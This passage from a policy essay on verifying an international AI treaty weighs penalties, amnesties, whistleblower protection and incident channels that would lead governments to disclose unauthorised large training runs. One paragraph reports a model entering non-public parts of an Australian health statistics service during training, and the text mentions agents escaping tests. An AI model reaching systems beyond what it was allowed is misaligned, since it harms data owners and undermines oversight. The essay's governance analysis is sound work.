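If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other members act to stop the work. Neither the duty to report nor this list of responses treats a government that came forward differently from one that inspectors caught. The council could be lenient, but a government deciding whether to confess would have no promise of leniency. Under another clause, members would assume that any unauthorised work beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, which makes confessing riskier.

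*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers self-reporting and verification but not enforcement, so it does not propose treating confessed breaches differently from discovered ones. It proposes physical inspections to check governments' own reports of where their chips are. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while most of their other methods need years of research first.

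Baker and colleagues divide computing into declared and undeclared uses. A laboratory can honestly declare a run that breaks the rules, so this division doesn't separate confessed breaches from discovered ones. Baker and colleagues also suggest that when a country refuses to cooperate with verification, members could presume a violation or treat the refusal itself as one. Either rule would penalise concealment without requiring inspectors to prove what the country was hiding. But Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes, so the presumption can be wrong.

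### What the United States and China are discussing

Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did establish a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government has announced training limits, inspections or penalties.

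In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that their next meeting is due in mid-December.

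EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, just before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel, which incidents a government should report or what would happen after an alert. The channel could carry warnings about accidents, but a government cannot yet use it to confess to breaking a limit, because there is no limit to break.

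### Six ways to encourage disclosure

**An amnesty on joining** would set r, the penalty for confessing, to zero for past activity that a government declares when it joins, but keep s, the penalty for hiding it. The draft treaty does something similar for existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 that had exceeded the training limit by mid-2025. They would let people keep using these models, partly because anyone can download many of them, but would limit further training of each to 10²³ operations.

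An amnesty gives inspectors a starting record to check later reports against. It could also set off a rush to train large models before the deadline, so negotiators would do better to limit the amnesty to work finished before they announce it. A second amnesty would be more dangerous than the first, because governments that expected one could cheat in the meantime. The American programme for undeclared money abroad increased tax evasion in much the same way.

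**Lower penalties for prompt disclosure** also reduce r, but for breaches after the treaty takes effect. The draft's complaints procedure could supply the deadlines. A government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It could get the full reduction if it discloses the breach before the complaint arrives, and a smaller one if it does so before the five days run out. This follows Kaplow and Shavell's advice to offer smaller reductions as the authority learns more.

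Reducing penalties too much for governments that report their own breaches would encourage more breaches. A reporting deadline that starts only when a breach is discovered, like the one in California's SB 53, would discourage governments from auditing their laboratories, so the treaty would need to require audits. It would also have to set the penalty reduction in advance. Otherwise the United States and China would have to agree on each case, and either might refuse to reduce its rival's penalty.

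**Independent verification** raises p, the chance of detection. Under the draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Each would also use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the other could not veto that.

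Coe and Vaynman warn that inspections can fail by revealing too much. Inspections can also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, close to the level below which nobody has to report a run. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, though research is harder to monitor than chips.

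**Protecting whistleblowers** also raises p, by reducing the personal risk of speaking up. The draft would let people report anonymously, cancel confidentiality agreements that would prevent this, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and make retaliation a separate violation. A government acting alone has no cartel partner who might confess first, but an engineer who might report it could create the same pressure to disclose. This works only if the government loses its discount once someone else has reported the breach.

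The weakness of relying on whistleblowers is that they need protection from the government they accuse. Other countries can offer asylum only to people who manage to leave, and may never hear about those punished at home. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but noted that governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

**Confidential reporting to a technical body** reduces c, the other costs of confessing, by keeping the breach out of the news. It can also protect part of V, the value of the secret, if the technical body keeps the details from rivals. The draft gives the two leading powers little of this protection, because its technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Beijing would therefore see any American confession.

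The body could instead tell members that a breach had occurred and ended, while keeping the code and methods to itself. Rivals would then have to trust its word that the work had stopped. As a compromise, it could let rivals' inspectors examine the evidence on site without taking copies, as the draft does with the data behind approved training runs. Inspectors would still remember what they saw, and members outside the inspection team could not tell whether the body had been too lenient with an offender.

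**Assistance and shared benefits** can make r negative, and they can also raise s if a government loses them when inspectors catch it lying. Under the draft, only members could own or run AI chips in quantities that need supervision. Losing that access would be a heavy penalty for a country that imports its chips, but a much lighter one for the United States, whose companies design them.

Helping a country that discloses a breach can also reward the breach. Giving extra computing power to a country that has just trained a forbidden model would be particularly unwise. It would be safer to pay for security, auditors or jobs outside restricted research. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Such help suits a country that has lost control of a laboratory, but it could hardly compensate a government for giving up a large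 military lead.

### Giving up the gains

To stop governments from profiting by confessing, a treaty can require them to end the forbidden activity and give up what it produced. Compliance is fairly easy to check for physical things such as Russia's CFC plants or South Africa's bombs.

A trained AI model is a file, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist. The staff also remember which methods worked and which failed, and inspectors can't remove those memories. A laboratory could use that knowledge to build a better model within the limit, or to repeat the forbidden run faster if the treaty collapsed.

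Suppose a forbidden training run is worth 100 to a government, with 60 of that in the model and 40 in what the researchers learned. Suppose also that inspectors can make sure the model is deleted. If the government confesses and faces no penalty, it loses the model but keeps knowledge worth 40. If it stays silent and has an even chance of being caught, it can expect to keep 70 on average, minus half the penalty for concealment. A penalty of 60 therefore makes confession as attractive as silence.

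But the government still gains 40 by breaking the rule. To remove that gain, the treaty body would have to penalize confessing governments by 40, and the penalty for concealment would then have to rise from 60 to 140. Knowledge that nobody can confiscate therefore makes the original breach more attractive, but it doesn't discourage confession, because the government keeps the knowledge whether or not it confesses.

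The treaty body could take something else of similar value, such as chips or part of the country's future training allowance. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than copies of a model. Setting the right amount would be hard, because the government has a strong incentive to claim that its researchers learned nothing useful. Sharing the results with every member would also remove the violator's advantage, but it would spread the knowledge that the treaty was meant to contain.

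### A laboratory breaks the limit

Suppose a government's auditors find that a domestic laboratory is training a model without permission and has already used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft treaty's limit. The government can stop the run and report it, stop it and say nothing, or secretly let it continue and use the model itself.

The numbers in this example are invented. The finished model is worth 30 to the government if it stays secret, and the government gives that up if it stops the run. Reporting the run brings other losses of 5, such as embarrassment. Other countries have a 40 per cent chance of discovering the run in time to respond if it continues, and a 20 per cent chance of discovering it if the government has quietly stopped it. Any penalty is 100.

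| Design | Report and stop | Stop and say nothing | Continue in secret | Best choice for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | −5 | 0 | +18 | Continue in secret |
| Penalty only for concealment | −5 | −20 | −22 | Report and stop |
| Penalty for every breach | −105 | −20 | −22 | Stop and say nothing |

With no penalties, the government has a 60 per cent chance of keeping a model worth 30, and loses nothing if other countries find out. Even a government that feared the model and wanted to stop would have no reason to report it unless the treaty offered help worth more than 5.

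If every breach carries the full penalty, the government stops the run and hides the evidence. Stopping removes the immediate danger, but other members never learn that a laboratory exceeded the limit without permission, so they cannot improve their monitoring. And if the model were worth more than about 33, the government would continue the run in secret.

Penalizing only concealment makes reporting the government's best choice by a wide margin, unless the model's value exceeds about 58. Above that, the government does better to continue the run and risk being caught. The government would also stop the run and say nothing if the draft's presumption of bad intent added more than 15 to the losses from reporting, through harsher inspections or suspicion from other countries. Members could avoid this by dropping the presumption for governments that report promptly and open the laboratory's records.

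A laboratory knows about its breach before the government does. If national law punishes the laboratory as severely for confessing as for being caught, it will probably hide the run, and the government may never get to decide whether to disclose it. The draft requires governments to penalise restricted research but lets them set the details. A government could similarly reduce the penalties for laboratories that confess, while still confiscating the model and punishing managers who broke the limit on purpose.

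### Should accidents have a separate channel?

Governments lose much less by reporting an accident than by revealing a forbidden programme, so it makes sense to ask for the two in different ways. A warning that AI agents have escaped from a test needs to reach other countries within hours. If the office that receives these warnings also investigates treaty violations, the government's lawyers may want to check every message before it goes out.

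The usual model for such a channel is a pair of centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They operate around the clock and also carry notifications under arms control treaties. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees value in a similar arrangement for AI but points out that private companies do the most advanced AI research, whereas governments control their own nuclear weapons, and that some hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them. A channel between governments can therefore carry only what companies report or officials discover.

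The two countries would also have to agree on what to report. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. It also describes how an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during training and evaluation in June 2026, apparently without reaching patients' records. A channel limited to Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about such an incident.

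The advantage of a single system with penalties is that nobody has to decide whether an event was an accident or a breach before reporting it. A separate channel with immunity gives violators a reason to call a breach an accident. In the laboratory example, suppose that a government running the project in secret can anticipate half of the discoveries and files an accident report before they happen. It now has only a 20 per cent chance of incurring the penalty of 100, and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5 by filing the report. The average result of continuing in secret improves from −22 to about −3, which is better than the −5 from honest reporting, so immunity for accidents has made the rule against concealment useless.

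An AI reporting channel could instead follow American aviation's example and protect only the report. Nobody could use an accident report as evidence, but inspectors could still find a forbidden training run through chip registers or whistleblowers. A government that wanted protection for the run itself would have to confess to it separately, before anyone else raised it.

Governments with secret programmes might still fear drawing attention to them, so the report could briefly describe the weakness and who else might have it, without naming the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, similarly suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Even a vague warning would be useful if other developers could learn from it which safeguard had failed.

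On balance, separate channels look better than a single one, provided that the immunity covers only the report. The draft treaty partly creates such a channel by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries that fall under the treaty's research restrictions, but the clause promises no immunity. It would be sensible to add that promise and extend the channel to escaped agents and other failures.

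### Would strong penalties keep the major powers out?

A treaty without the United States or China cannot do much to limit AI, and either can refuse to join. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A government that objects to rules in general will object more strongly to rules with sanctions.

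Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty lacks sufficient political will, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests. Their draft makes joining easier by requiring the council to decide by consensus, but the council could then find the United States in breach only if the United States agreed. The formal penalty, s, would be close to zero for the two countries most able to build a dangerous system, while smaller members would face the full penalty. Neither of the two countries would be likely to sign without this veto.

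Downs's comparison of environmental treaties offers some optimism, because those that started with few members and strong enforcement later attracted many more members. An AI treaty could start that way only if both leading powers joined. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Each power could still punish the other without the council's approval, by cutting trade or resuming its own training. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. Retaliation between equals is probably the only penalty that could apply to either power. But resuming training would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop, so a government that fears AI might hesitate to do it. Smaller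 steps, such as suspending approvals for the violator's medium-sized training runs, would be easier to carry out.

A treaty's design affects how much a government has to fear from joining. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a domestic laboratory breaks the limit without the government's knowledge, and the other numbers are the same as before. If the treaty punishes every breach, the government loses 20 even with its best response, or 2 a year on average. If the treaty punishes only concealment, the government can report the breach and lose 5, or 0.5 a year on average. A government that means to comply can therefore accept a heavy penalty for lying more easily than one for every breach. It would still worry about being wrongly accused, so inspectors would need strong evidence of deception before imposing the penalty.

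Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency. Members could begin with the incident channel, then exchange chip registers, then agree on penalties for false registers, and later on penalties for training too large a model. They would commit to less at first, and inspectors would gain some experience before a mistake could lead to sanctions. But governments might stop at the stage with no penalties, while better algorithms make forbidden training harder to detect each year.
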